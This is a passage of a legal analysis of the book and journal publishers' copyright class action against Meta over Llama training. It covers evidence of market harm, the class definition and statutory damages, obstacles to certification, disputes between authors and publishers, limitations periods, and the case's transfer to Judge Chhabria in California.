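The Kadrey authors lost because they lacked evidence of market harm. Naming Zuckerberg does not supply that evidence, though the publishers' own records might. But the publishers also want to represent a class that could cover millions of books and articles, which raises disputes about ownership that the thirteen authors' individual claims did not.

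### What the publishers can add

A publisher has years of sales figures for its whole list, so an economist can make comparisons that a single novelist's royalty statements for a few books would not allow. Hachette could compare sales in genres where AI-written books are common with sales in genres where they are rare, before and after those books appeared. Hachette and Macmillan could also look for a slow decline in sales across many titles, which Meta's expert in Kadrey did not test for.

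The educational and scientific publishers have other useful records. The *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* says that students often buy study aids, solutions manuals, homework questions and adaptive software along with a textbook. A chatbot that answers homework questions competes more directly with those products than with the textbook, so lost sales might appear there first. Elsevier sells universities and hospitals access to ScienceDirect, its database of articles, and when a customer cancels, Elsevier may well know why. All five publishers should also know what AI companies have offered them for licenses.

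The publishers tell the court that they and their lawyers have the money to pursue the case, which would let them put these records to use. They will need that money if they hire an expert to train versions of a model with and without copyrighted books.

The Next Web's *Five major publishers are suing Meta over Llama* (2026) said in its headline that the publishers "have evidence that the previous plaintiffs did not." That was premature, because the publishers gave no sales figures of their own when they sued. Meta will also get to examine their records, and it could use any that show steady or rising sales.

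### Facts are easier to replace and harder to protect

Textbooks and journal articles may get less protection than novels under the second fair use factor because they are factual. But readers may also replace them more easily, which would help the publishers on the fourth factor.

Six textbook authors and one author's company made the argument about substitutes in more detail when they filed their own suit, *Sullivan v. Meta*, in California in July 2026. In their *Class Action Complaint* (Sullivan, Saladin and colleagues, 2026), they point out that an instructor chooses a college textbook but the student pays for it, so the student has a strong reason to look for something free and "good enough." By contrast, they say, a casual reader who wants a J.K. Rowling novel will not accept a substitute by another author or by a language model. Meta will probably quote that contrast against Hachette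 and Macmillan.

The argument has weaknesses even for textbooks. A student whose instructor assigns problems from a particular edition still needs that edition, however well Llama explains the subject. And Sullivan and colleagues allege only that schools "may consider" dropping textbooks for AI, not that any school has.

The textbook authors concede that copyright does not cover trigonometry or the respiratory system. They claim protection for an author's selection and order of topics, examples, explanations and "pedagogical style," although copyright may not protect that style. Meta can argue that a nursing student who learns the bones of the hand from Llama has taken only facts. In the Google Books case, the appeals court said a lost sale does not count when the reader needed only a historical fact from the book.

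This argument should carry less weight with Judge Chhabria than with judges who reject the dilution theory.

### Who is in the class

The publishers define their class in paragraph 167 of the complaint. To be a member, a person or company must own a copyright in a work that meets three conditions:

- It is a book with an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, or a journal article with a DOI or ISSN. A DOI identifies an individual article, while an ISSN identifies the journal.
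- Meta downloaded it by torrent or in a web scrape, uploaded it by torrent, or copied it to develop or train a Llama model, in each case without the owner's authorization.
- Someone registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within three months of publication, or else within five years of publication and before Meta copied it.

The registration deadlines come from the Copyright Act. An owner generally cannot get statutory damages for copying that began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication. Registration within five years of publication also creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, so the publishers would not have to prove validity for each work. The class definition closely follows the one that Judge Alsup approved in Bartz, but adds journal articles, web scrapes and training.

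Three invented works show how the deadlines apply.

| Work | Published | Registered | Meta's first copy | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | March 2019 | April 2019 | October 2022 | Yes |
| Journal article | June 2020 | Never | April 2023 | No |
| Textbook | January 2021 | March 2023 | October 2022 | No |

The novel qualifies because its publisher registered it within three months. Its author may qualify too, since the class includes "legal or beneficial owners." A beneficial owner is typically an author who has signed over the rights in return for royalties.

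The textbook is outside the class because its publisher registered it five months after Meta copied it. It would be in the class if Meta had first copied it in 2024. Membership can therefore depend on when Meta first downloaded a particular file, and the publishers will need Meta's records to find that date.

The article fails because nobody registered it. It may be hard to tell whether an article is registered. Journal publishers can register whole issues in groups, but Authors Alliance's *Elsevier is Suing Meta For Whom?* (2026) explains that such a registration covers an article only if it was first published in that issue and the claimant fully owned it at the time. Many researchers post a version of their article online before the journal publishes it, which may count as first publication. Authors Alliance concludes that many journal registrations won't cover the articles in those issues.

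Many academics would not be class members even if their articles are covered. They typically sign their copyrights over to the journal and receive no royalties, so only the publisher is an owner. Authors Alliance's *Surprise* (2026) notes that these academics could not opt out and would have no direct say in a settlement. Grove's *'Open season' on scholars' rights if Elsevier loses Meta fight* quotes a scholar who thought any payout would be "just more money for Elsevier."

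### From $75 million to $15 billion

Courts award statutory damages for each work infringed, so the total grows with the size of the class. For an invented class of 100,000 works, the totals would be:

| Award per work | Total for 100,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $75 million |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $3 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $15 billion |

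The same class would receive $300 million at the Bartz settlement's rate of roughly $3,000 per work. The real class could be much larger, because the publishers say Meta infringed "likely millions of works." For two million works, the minimum would be $1.5 billion.

An owner gets one award per work, however many times Meta copied it. The publishers' separate claims over downloading, training and uploading give them more chances to win but do not multiply the award. The claim over copyright management information has its own range of damages, $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

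The journals raise another difficulty, because the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when a court calculates damages. If Elsevier registered an issue containing 20 articles, Meta could argue that it owes one award, not 20. Elsevier would have a decent answer, since courts in the Ninth Circuit often ask whether each part has its own economic value, and Elsevier sells articles individually.

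These sums put pressure on a defendant even if it expects to win. A 10% chance of losing $15 billion is an expected loss of $1.5 billion. A jury would probably not award the maximum for every work, and a judge could reduce a grossly excessive award. But a company can't know where in the range a jury's award will fall, which makes going to trial risky.

Certifying a class turns a manageable risk for the defendant into a huge one. In Bartz, Authors Alliance asked the Ninth Circuit on August 7, 2025, to review Alsup's decision to certify a class. The parties announced their settlement less than a month later, so the appeals court never decided whether he was right. A larger class also has an advantage for a defendant that settles, because more people give up their claims. Meta can probably afford to resist longer than Anthropic could, and it has a favorable ruling on downloading that Anthropic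 lacked. It would have more reason to settle if Chhabria ruled against it on uploading.

### Obstacles to certification

Before certifying a class, a judge must find that its members' claims have enough in common, that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and that those plaintiffs will represent everyone fairly. If the class seeks money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. The publishers have good common questions, such as whether Meta torrented LibGen and whether it did so willfully, but the individual questions are harder to avoid.

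Copyright owners have rarely won class certification. White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) counted about ten attempts to certify an intellectual property class in the United States since 2003, nearly all unsuccessful. The judge in a suit by England's Premier League against YouTube called the case a "Frankenstein monster posing as a class action." In July 2026, a California judge was inclined to reject a class of artists who say that Meta let advertisers use their work, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads*.

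#### Who owns each book?

In Bartz, Anthropic argued that it was too difficult to match the pirated books with their copyright owners. Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified a class anyway, but limited it to two pirate libraries. It left out Books3, whose files were harder to identify reliably. The publishers' class includes Books3 and text from web scrapes, which may contain only part of a book and no title page.

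Publishing contracts also make it harder to establish who owns the rights. Different companies may hold the hardcover, e-book and foreign rights to one novel, and the rights may have returned to the author when the book went out of print. Authors Alliance, which supports fair use and dislikes these class actions, estimated that spending only 30 minutes on each of 440,000 works in the Bartz settlement would take 220,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

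Licenses are a related problem. Authors Alliance points out that one of Elsevier's five sample articles, on a rare liver tumor, is free to read on a government website. Other articles carry Creative Commons licenses, which let anyone copy a work under certain conditions. It is unsettled whether such a license allows AI training. The publishers' class covers only works that Meta copied "without such owner's authorization," so Chhabria might have to interpret the licenses just to decide who is in the class.

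Judge Eumi Lee faced similar questions in a suit over Google's AI models, and in 2025 she struck the plaintiffs' class allegations because membership depended on whether a person would win. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit* (2025) reported that she suggested including everyone who owned a copyright in a work Google had used for training. The publishers' definition is less vulnerable because an owner who never authorized the copying could still lose on fair use, but dropping the words about authorization would be safer. At a February 2026 hearing, Lee considered whether Google's many existing licenses made a class impractical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026).

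#### One class, many markets

Market harm may be the hardest issue for the publishers to prove for the whole class. Chhabria expects dilution to affect some kinds of books much more than others, so Meta's fair use defense could be strong against some class members and weak against others. The sample works include a children's novel about a robot, a barbering textbook and an article about treating incontinence, and no single sales study could cover all three.

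The publishers could ask for subclasses, such as romance novels, textbooks and medical journals, each with its own evidence. They could also seek a class only for the torrenting claims. If Meta uploaded complete books to strangers, the harm is much the same for any book still on sale. The publishers' evidence of market harm from training is more likely to help them win on their own works than certify a class.

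#### Would individual suits be better?

Statutory damages also make it easier for authors to sue without a class. An author with one registered book could receive as much as $150,000, which is enough to interest a lawyer who can group many authors. Chhabria took over three more author suits on October 28, 2026, including two of the near-identical suits that authors filed in their own names that month, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). Meta can cite such suits as proof that owners don't need a class action. The publishers can answer that no court could handle millions of works in groups of about 60 authors.

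### When authors and publishers disagree

The publishers tell the court they have no interests "antagonistic to those of the Class." Some textbook authors disagree. On May 29, 2026, Kenneth Saladin, who writes anatomy textbooks for McGraw Hill, asked to join the publishers' suit to protect textbook authors' interests. The court in Manhattan quickly refused but said he could ask again when it considered class certification. Saladin and others filed *Sullivan v. Meta* five weeks later.

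All the plaintiffs in Sullivan have ties to the publishers. Saladin, Zvi Bodie and Alan Marcus write for McGraw Hill, Kevin Patton for Elsevier and Dana Loewy for Cengage, while a Macmillan subsidiary publishes some of Michael Sullivan's mathematics textbooks. Bodie and Marcus co-wrote *Essentials of Investments*, which McGraw Hill lists among its sample works. They and McGraw Hill are therefore suing the same defendants over the same book in separate cases, although only one statutory award is available for each infringed work.

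Publishers and authors are likely to disagree about how to divide any money from the suit. Saladin alleged that during the Bartz settlement a major educational publisher emailed its authors to say that many of them should claim only their royalty rate, for example 10%. Other works in that settlement had a default split of 50-50. Before legal fees, an author's share of a $3,000 payment would be $300 at 10% and $1,500 at 50%.

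In the fall of 2026, the Sullivan authors asked Chhabria to appoint their lawyers as interim counsel for a subclass of textbook authors. The publishers objected on October 6, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026). They said that:

- The request was premature, because judges normally choose class counsel at certification, which in Sullivan is at least 15 months away.
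- Any conflict over dividing the money is speculative until there is money to divide.
- Authors and publishers "rise or fall together" in proving infringement, because they own interests in the same works.
- Their own proposed class already includes textbook authors, and their complaint already covers dilution and substitution.

The Kadrey authors objected too. PayAuthors' *Kadrey authors also oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) reported that they called Sullivan "a repackaged version of the Kadrey cases" and noted that the Bartz settlement had put authors and publishers in one class. When the textbook authors asked to lead a subclass in the Google litigation, both Google and the existing plaintiffs' lawyers opposed them, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). Lawyers have an obvious interest in these fights because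 leading a class can earn them a large share of the fees.

The publishers are probably right that Chhabria doesn't need to divide money that nobody has won. But some of the conflict could arise much sooner, because a publisher that claims lost licensing fees must show that its contract with the author gave it the right to license the book for AI training. On that question, Chhabria's finding in Kadrey favors trade-book authors.

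Authors and publishers may also want different settlements. Elsevier could agree to let Meta train on its articles in return for future payments, which would do little for a researcher who gets no royalties. Authors Alliance doubts that Elsevier can fairly represent academics, since many have boycotted the company over its business practices. That overstates the problem a little, because academics who own no rights are not in the class. Those who kept some rights have a better case for separate representation.

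### Did the publishers sue in time?

A copyright owner has three years to sue after a claim accrues. The publishers sued on May 5, 2026, more than three years after some of the copying they allege. Each new act of copying starts its own three-year period, so the 2024 downloads from Anna's Archive are within the limit. Claims over the earlier copying are timely only if they accrued later than the copying itself.

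The Ninth Circuit starts the limitations period when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this rule is correct, but in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) it assumed so and held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for older infringements too.

| Copying | Three years from the copying | Three years from discovery |
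|---|---|---|
| LibGen, October 2022 | October 2025: too late | Probably timely |
| Books3 and training Llama 1, by February 2023 | February 2026: too late | Disputed |
| LibGen, April 2023 | April 2026: too late | Probably timely |
| Anna's Archive, 2024 | 2027: timely | Timely |

The date of discovery matters most for Books3, which Meta named as a source when it released Llama 1 in February 2023. Meta can argue that large publishers should have investigated then, which would make their claim more than two months late. Sullivan and colleagues argue that owners could not have known until the Kadrey authors sued on July 7, 2023. By that measure, the publishers sued two months before the deadline, and Sullivan was filed five days before it, on July 2, 2026. Meta's use of LibGen was better hidden, and the textbook authors say it became known only when the court unsealed Meta's records in January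 2025.

If the discovery argument fails, the publishers might rely on *Kadrey*. In *American Pipe & Construction v. Utah* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a proposed class action pauses the time limit for everyone in the proposed class. Otherwise people would have to file their own suits in case the court rejected the class. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs have been asking to represent a class since July 2023, when claims over the October 2022 downloads had more than two years left to run. Elsevier could therefore argue that its claims have not expired. Meta would presumably answer that a suit about novels and memoirs gave it no warning of claims over medical journals.

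This pause would not help the publishers' class. In *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), shareholders filed a third class action after courts refused to certify two earlier ones and the time limit passed. The Supreme Court ruled that the earlier cases preserved the shareholders' individual claims but not their right to start a new class action. No court has refused to certify a class in *Kadrey*, so the publishers could try to argue that *China Agritech* is different. But the Court reasoned that anyone who wants to lead a class should come forward early, and the publishers waited almost three years.

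Without the discovery rule, the named publishers might therefore keep their claims over the copying in 2022 and early 2023 while the rest of the class lost theirs, at least in this suit. The practical loss might be modest, because Meta probably copied many of the same books again from Anna's Archive in 2024, and the publishers sued over those copies in time.

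## From Manhattan to Judge Chhabria's court

The publishers quoted Judge Chhabria's opinion in their complaint but filed it in Manhattan, across the country from his court. The case moved to his court five and a half months later. The move changes which appeals court's rulings apply and puts the market dilution argument before the judge who did the most to develop it.

### Why New York

A copyright owner can sue a company in any federal district whose courts have jurisdiction over the company for that claim. In the *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, the publishers argue that this includes Manhattan. They point out that New York has been the center of American publishing for more than two centuries and that Elsevier, Hachette and Macmillan have their headquarters there. Of the other plaintiffs, Cengage is based in Kentucky, McGraw Hill in Ohio, and Turow in Florida.

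The publishers also say that Meta has about 5,000 employees in Manhattan, advertises its AI products on billboards in Times Square, and co-sponsored a Llama programming contest in the city in 2025. Most of this shows only that Meta does business in New York. The allegations about who worked there are more useful. The publishers say that Meta's longtime chief AI scientist and the senior manager of its Llama research team were based in New York, that several New York employees "pushed for, implemented, and helped conceal" the torrenting, and that the employee behind the April 2023 message about "MZ" worked there.

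Zuckerberg was harder to sue in New York because he works in Menlo Park, California. To keep him in the case, the publishers relied on a New York law that covers out-of-state defendants who do business in the state or cause certain injuries there. He could have argued that the law did not cover running a California company from California.

Authors Alliance called the choice of New York strategic. It gave the publishers a convenient home court and raised Meta's costs. The case law may also have attracted them, though they don't say so in the complaint. Trial judges in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit, which has issued some rulings useful to publishers.

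In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit held that scanning printed books and lending the digital copies was not transformative, because the copies served the same purpose as the originals. The Internet Archive lost even though it offered expert evidence that its lending had not hurt sales and the publishers had no sales data. A New York judge might therefore have expected more from Meta than Chhabria did, although the Internet Archive gave readers whole books and Llama generally doesn't.

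The Second Circuit has also been more willing than Chhabria to count lost licensing fees as market harm. Besides the *Texaco* photocopying case, the publishers could have cited *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), about a service that recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search for and watch clips. The court thought the service was somewhat transformative but still ruled for Fox, partly because TVEyes had avoided paying for a license. That ruling suits the publishers' needs better than *Texaco*, in which the copying was not transformative. Meta would have answered that TVEyes showed its customers Fox's own programs.

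Meta would have had a strong New York precedent of its own. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit approved Google's scanning of more than 20 million books without permission, because the search tool gave people information about the books without replacing them. The court said the case "tests the boundaries of fair use," and a program that writes books may well fall outside those boundaries. Still, a technology company had copied whole libraries for profit and won. New York law was better for the publishers on licensing fees, but it did not clearly favor them overall.

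### Meta's request to move the case

Meta asked the New York court to send the suit to the Northern District of California on two grounds, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement* that it filed with the Kadrey authors in June 2026:

- **Convenience.** Under section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code, a judge may move a case to another district where the plaintiff could have filed it, for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and "in the interest of justice."
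- **The first-to-file rule.** When two suits in different federal courts overlap substantially, the court with the earlier suit should ordinarily hear both. Judges created this rule to avoid duplicated work and conflicting decisions.

Kadrey was almost three years old when the publishers sued. Meta said the publishers' claims overlapped with those still open in Kadrey and with the training claims Chhabria had already decided. The California case also had a large body of evidence, including depositions of 25 Meta witnesses. The Kadrey plaintiffs point out that most of those depositions took place before they knew about the torrenting, so the publishers will presumably want to question some of the same witnesses.

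Meta filed its motion on June 26. The publishers had said they would oppose it, but Authors Alliance thought Meta had a strong case. Earlier cases also favored Meta. A group of authors including the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee sued Meta in Manhattan in October 2023, and their case was in California by December, as Akin Gump's *Further Consolidation of Meta Copyright Cases in California* (2024) recounts. Chhabria later combined it with Kadrey. Anthropic got a similar result in June 2024, when a court in Tennessee sent the music publishers' suit to California, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Anthropic Wins Transfer to California in AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

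Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the transfer on September 25, 2026. PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026) gives that date and links to the order, but some summaries say the case moved in October. Both dates are probably right, because the Manhattan court ordinarily waits a week before sending a transferred case on. The publishers' California case number, 11415, is also five below that of *Hobbs v. Meta*, which left New York on October 5, so the California court probably opened both files in early October.

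PayAuthors' *Authors in Hobbs v. Meta, transferred from New York* (2026) describes Hobbs, a class action by authors over Meta's torrenting of LibGen and Anna's Archive. The authors also sued in Manhattan, 17 days after the publishers. After Castel's ruling, they told their own judge that they still saw strong reasons to stay in New York but would agree to a transfer "for reasons of efficiency." The judge signed the agreement three days later.

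### Two other transfer requests

New York judges don't always send AI cases to California. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to move *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, a suit by the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* against a San Francisco company that makes an AI search engine. In *Opinion and Order*, Failla (2025) found most of the usual factors for a transfer under section 1404(a) neutral. The documents were electronic, both sides had money, and each side had witnesses near its preferred court. She also considered the two courts equally able to apply federal copyright law.

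Only two considerations favored either side. Perplexity had developed its product mainly in California, which slightly supported a transfer. But the plaintiffs had chosen to sue in their home state, and judges give that choice considerable weight. Failla decided Perplexity's reasons were not strong enough to override their choice.

The publishers could have made much the same argument against Meta. But Meta, unlike Perplexity, could point to an earlier suit in California. Google can too, and is doing so in *Hachette v. Google*, a proposed class action that publishers and authors filed in Manhattan in 2026 over Google's Gemini models. Authors had already been suing Google in California, before Judge Eumi Lee.

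In his *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (Nikolaides, 2026), Google's lawyer cited a 2008 Second Circuit decision that when convenience is evenly balanced, the later case should ordinarily go to the first court. A tie therefore favors the defendant if there is an earlier suit, but otherwise favors the plaintiff, as it more or less did in Perplexity. Nikolaides added that a plaintiff's choice of court counts for less if the plaintiff lives elsewhere or wants to represent a widely scattered class. Both points would also apply to the suit against Meta.

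| Suit filed in Manhattan | Earlier suit in California | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones v. Perplexity | None raised | Judge Failla kept it in New York (August 2025) |
| Elsevier v. Meta | Kadrey | Judge Castel sent it to California (September 2026) |
| Hobbs v. Meta | Kadrey | The authors agreed to move (October 2026) |
| Hachette v. Google | The authors' suit before Judge Lee | Judge Preska reserved her decision (October 2026) |

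Google has some arguments that Meta did not need. Nikolaides said that the publishers tried to join the California suit before they filed in New York, and told Judge Lee that a substantial part of the events had happened in California. He called the new suit a "late-breaking attempt at forum-shopping." The publishers replied that some of their claims fall outside the California class and that some Google employees in New York work on AI or licensing.

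Judge Loretta Preska heard both sides on October 8 and did not rule that day, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). Hachette is a plaintiff in both suits, so it could still get a New York ruling on AI training if she keeps the Google case.

### From one California court to one judge

Castel's order sent the case to Chhabria's district but did not assign it to him. On October 14, the publishers asked Chhabria to find their suit related to Kadrey and said Meta agreed, as reported in PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned* (2026). They argued that both suits concern Meta's torrenting and its training of Llama on pirated books and articles, and that having one judge would avoid duplicated work and conflicting results.

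The motion is weak evidence that the publishers had decided they wanted Chhabria after all, because the district's Local Rule 3-12 requires a party that knows of a related case to tell the court. The publishers' reasons also closely follow the rule's definition of related cases, which covers suits that involve substantially the same parties or events and would be wasteful to run before different judges. If the publishers had not filed the motion, Meta could have, or another judge could have referred the case, as Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín did with Christopher Farnsworth's suit against Meta in her *Referral for Purpose of Determining Relationship* (2024). Farnsworth is now one of the Kadrey plaintiffs.

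Chhabria granted the request on October 22, in an order that PayAuthors identifies as number 876 on the Kadrey docket. The case should now proceed before him. He has not merged it with Kadrey, although he did merge the suits by Farnsworth and Huckabee's group. The publishers keep their own complaint, lawyers and schedule, and the 2025 fair use ruling still does not bind them.

### Ninth Circuit law

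All six of the publishers' counts are federal, so Chhabria will apply Ninth Circuit law to the whole case, whichever of Meta's two grounds persuaded Castel. Federal law is supposed to be the same everywhere, so a judge who receives a transferred case follows the appeals court above him on federal claims, even though appeals courts often read the same statute differently. The Ninth Circuit said so in *Newton v. Thomason* (1994). For state claims, the original state's law generally still applies after a transfer for convenience, because under *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964) a defendant who gets a transfer cannot also get a different state's law.

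The publishers can still cite the Second Circuit's rulings, and Chhabria can follow them if he finds them convincing and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled otherwise. He discussed both the Google Books and Internet Archive cases in 2025. The move probably hurts the publishers most on licensing fees, because *Texaco* and *TVEyes* would have been binding on a New York judge. Chhabria has already relied on a Ninth Circuit case to exclude those fees when the use is transformative.

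The claim over deleted copyright notices may also be harder to win in California. In dismissing the authors' version of it, Chhabria (2025) relied on a Ninth Circuit case about people who reasonably believe that their copying is fair use. He concluded that "in the Ninth Circuit," someone who correctly believes he is assisting fair use cannot intend to assist infringement. A New York judge might have agreed, but would have been free to decide the question independently.

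The Ninth Circuit's older cases could be a problem for the publishers' dilution theory. The law firm Fenwick wrote in 2025 that Judge Alsup's rejection of the theory was consistent with that court's fair use rulings, and it cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), one of the console cases that Meta relied on in Kadrey. The Ninth Circuit thought that Accolade's copying had led to more independently designed games, the kind of creative growth that copyright is meant to encourage. Meta can make the same argument about an increase in books. Chhabria distinguished the console cases in 2025, and the distinction seems fair, but the Ninth Circuit will have the final say on how to read its own cases.

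### What it means to have Judge Chhabria

Judge Chhabria is a very favorable trial judge for the publishers on dilution. They don't have to persuade him that sales lost to AI-written books can count as market harm, because he argued at length in his 2025 opinion that they can. They also know what evidence he wants. In New York, they might have spent a year or more developing that evidence only to find that the judge agreed with Alsup.

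But Chhabria can change his mind about dilution, since his remarks on it were probably dictum, and Meta will certainly ask him to. If the publishers win on dilution, Meta will appeal, and the Ninth Circuit will review the legal question without deferring to him. The publishers therefore have good reason to build a case that could survive without the dilution theory, for example by proving that Llama repeats long passages or that Meta uploaded whole books.

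On other issues, the publishers would probably have preferred a judge who had not yet taken a position. Chhabria has rejected the licensing theory, and he has refused to judge the downloads separately from training, though he now seems less sure about that.

Judge Chhabria has also expressed doubts about certifying a class in Kadrey. According to a June 2026 filing by Meta, he asked at a hearing that February whether it might be better to wait for another class action based on AI training. The publishers filed one three months later. If he still leans that way, their suit could become the main class action for copyright owners, rather than Kadrey. But the remark may have been only a passing thought, and the publishers would still face many of the obstacles to certifying their class.

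The move also makes the claims against Zuckerberg easier to pursue. He can no longer argue that the court lacks jurisdiction over him, because he works in the district. A federal court can generally order a party or a company's officer to testify at trial only in a state where that person lives, works or regularly does business in person, so a San Francisco jury is more likely to hear from Zuckerberg in person than a Manhattan jury would have been. But Meta's New York employees, including the one who wrote about "MZ," may now be too far away to be forced to attend, and the publishers may have to use recorded depositions.

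### The early appeal that Chhabria refused

While the publishers were still in New York, the Kadrey authors tried to get the Ninth Circuit to decide whether downloading from a pirate library can be fair use. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Under section 1292(b) of the judicial code, a trial judge can allow an earlier appeal if three conditions are met:

1. The order involves a controlling question of law.
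2. There is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer.
3. An immediate appeal may bring the litigation to an end sooner.

The Ninth Circuit must then agree to take the case. Chhabria had warned the authors at a hearing that it rarely does, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026).

In their motion of June 8, 2026, the authors asked whether downloading books from a pirate library can be fair because the company later uses them to train AI. They called this "a pivotal question of law that no court of appeals has addressed," as quoted in MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling* (2026), and pointed to the disagreement between Chhabria and Alsup. They did not ask for immediate review of their loss on dilution but kept the right to appeal it later.

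Meta replied on June 22 that none of the conditions was met. It argued that the two judges had reached different results because the facts differed. It also said that a split between two trial judges is rarely enough, and that the authors had waited almost a year. In Meta's view, they were asking the Ninth Circuit to decide an easy question while leaving the hard one, dilution, for later.

Both sides had changed position since the previous summer. In July 2025, Meta had argued that an early appeal made sense if the rest of the case stopped in the meantime. The authors had at first wanted the same thing, then backed away. Meta's explanation for its change is reasonable. In 2025, Kadrey was the only case of its kind against Meta before Chhabria. By June 2026 there were four more, and the authors were no longer asking him to pause anything, so an appeal would not have saved much work.

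Chhabria denied the motion on July 8, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. He did not accept Meta's view that the download question was easy. He denied the motion because he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the Meta cases and wanted the Ninth Circuit to get all the important issues together "as part of a tidy package," as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

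The decision matters more to the publishers now than it did in July, because a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind Chhabria but would not have bound a judge in New York. If the authors had won, Meta could not have defended against the publishers' downloading count just by pointing to the training that followed. Instead, the publishers will have to persuade Chhabria or wait for an appeal.

### The Meta cases in December 2026

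*Kadrey* and *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta*, a suit by the publisher of the business magazine *Entrepreneur*, are on the same schedule for summary judgment. The dates below come from the joint statement of June 2026, except the trial date, which PayAuthors reported in October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 20, 2026 | Deadline for questioning expert witnesses |
| December 11, 2026 | Plaintiffs' opening brief |
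| January 11, 2027 | Meta's opening brief |
| January 29, 2027 | Plaintiffs' second brief |
| February 12, 2027 | Meta's second brief |
| February 25, 2027 | Hearing |
| May 3, 2027 | First trial in a Meta case |

PayAuthors does not name the case that will go to trial in May, but Entrepreneur Media's is the most likely. It is far enough along, and because it has only one plaintiff, it doesn't have to wait for a decision on a class, as Kadrey does. In March, Chhabria declined to dismiss its claim of contributory infringement over the torrenting. A trial could be shorter than planned, or unnecessary, if he decides most of the issues after the February hearing.

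Chhabria also has the individual suits by Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cognella and Cambronne. On October 28 he added *Hobbs* and two of the individual-author suits filed that month, *Older* and *Sheard*. According to PayAuthors, he told the parties in that order that he would reset their case management conferences and they would have to reschedule any pending motion hearings.

The publishers' suit is well behind the older cases because it took five and a half months to settle which judge would hear it. Meta may not try very hard to have the main claims dismissed. In April it answered the Kadrey authors' latest complaint rather than moving to dismiss it, and many of the factual disputes are the same. Zuckerberg has more reason to move to dismiss, since the claims against him are newer and depend more on inference.

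Meta says that plaintiffs in some of the related cases are already pursuing the dilution theory. Being behind those cases could help the publishers, who may see how Chhabria treats other plaintiffs' sales data before they have to show him their own.
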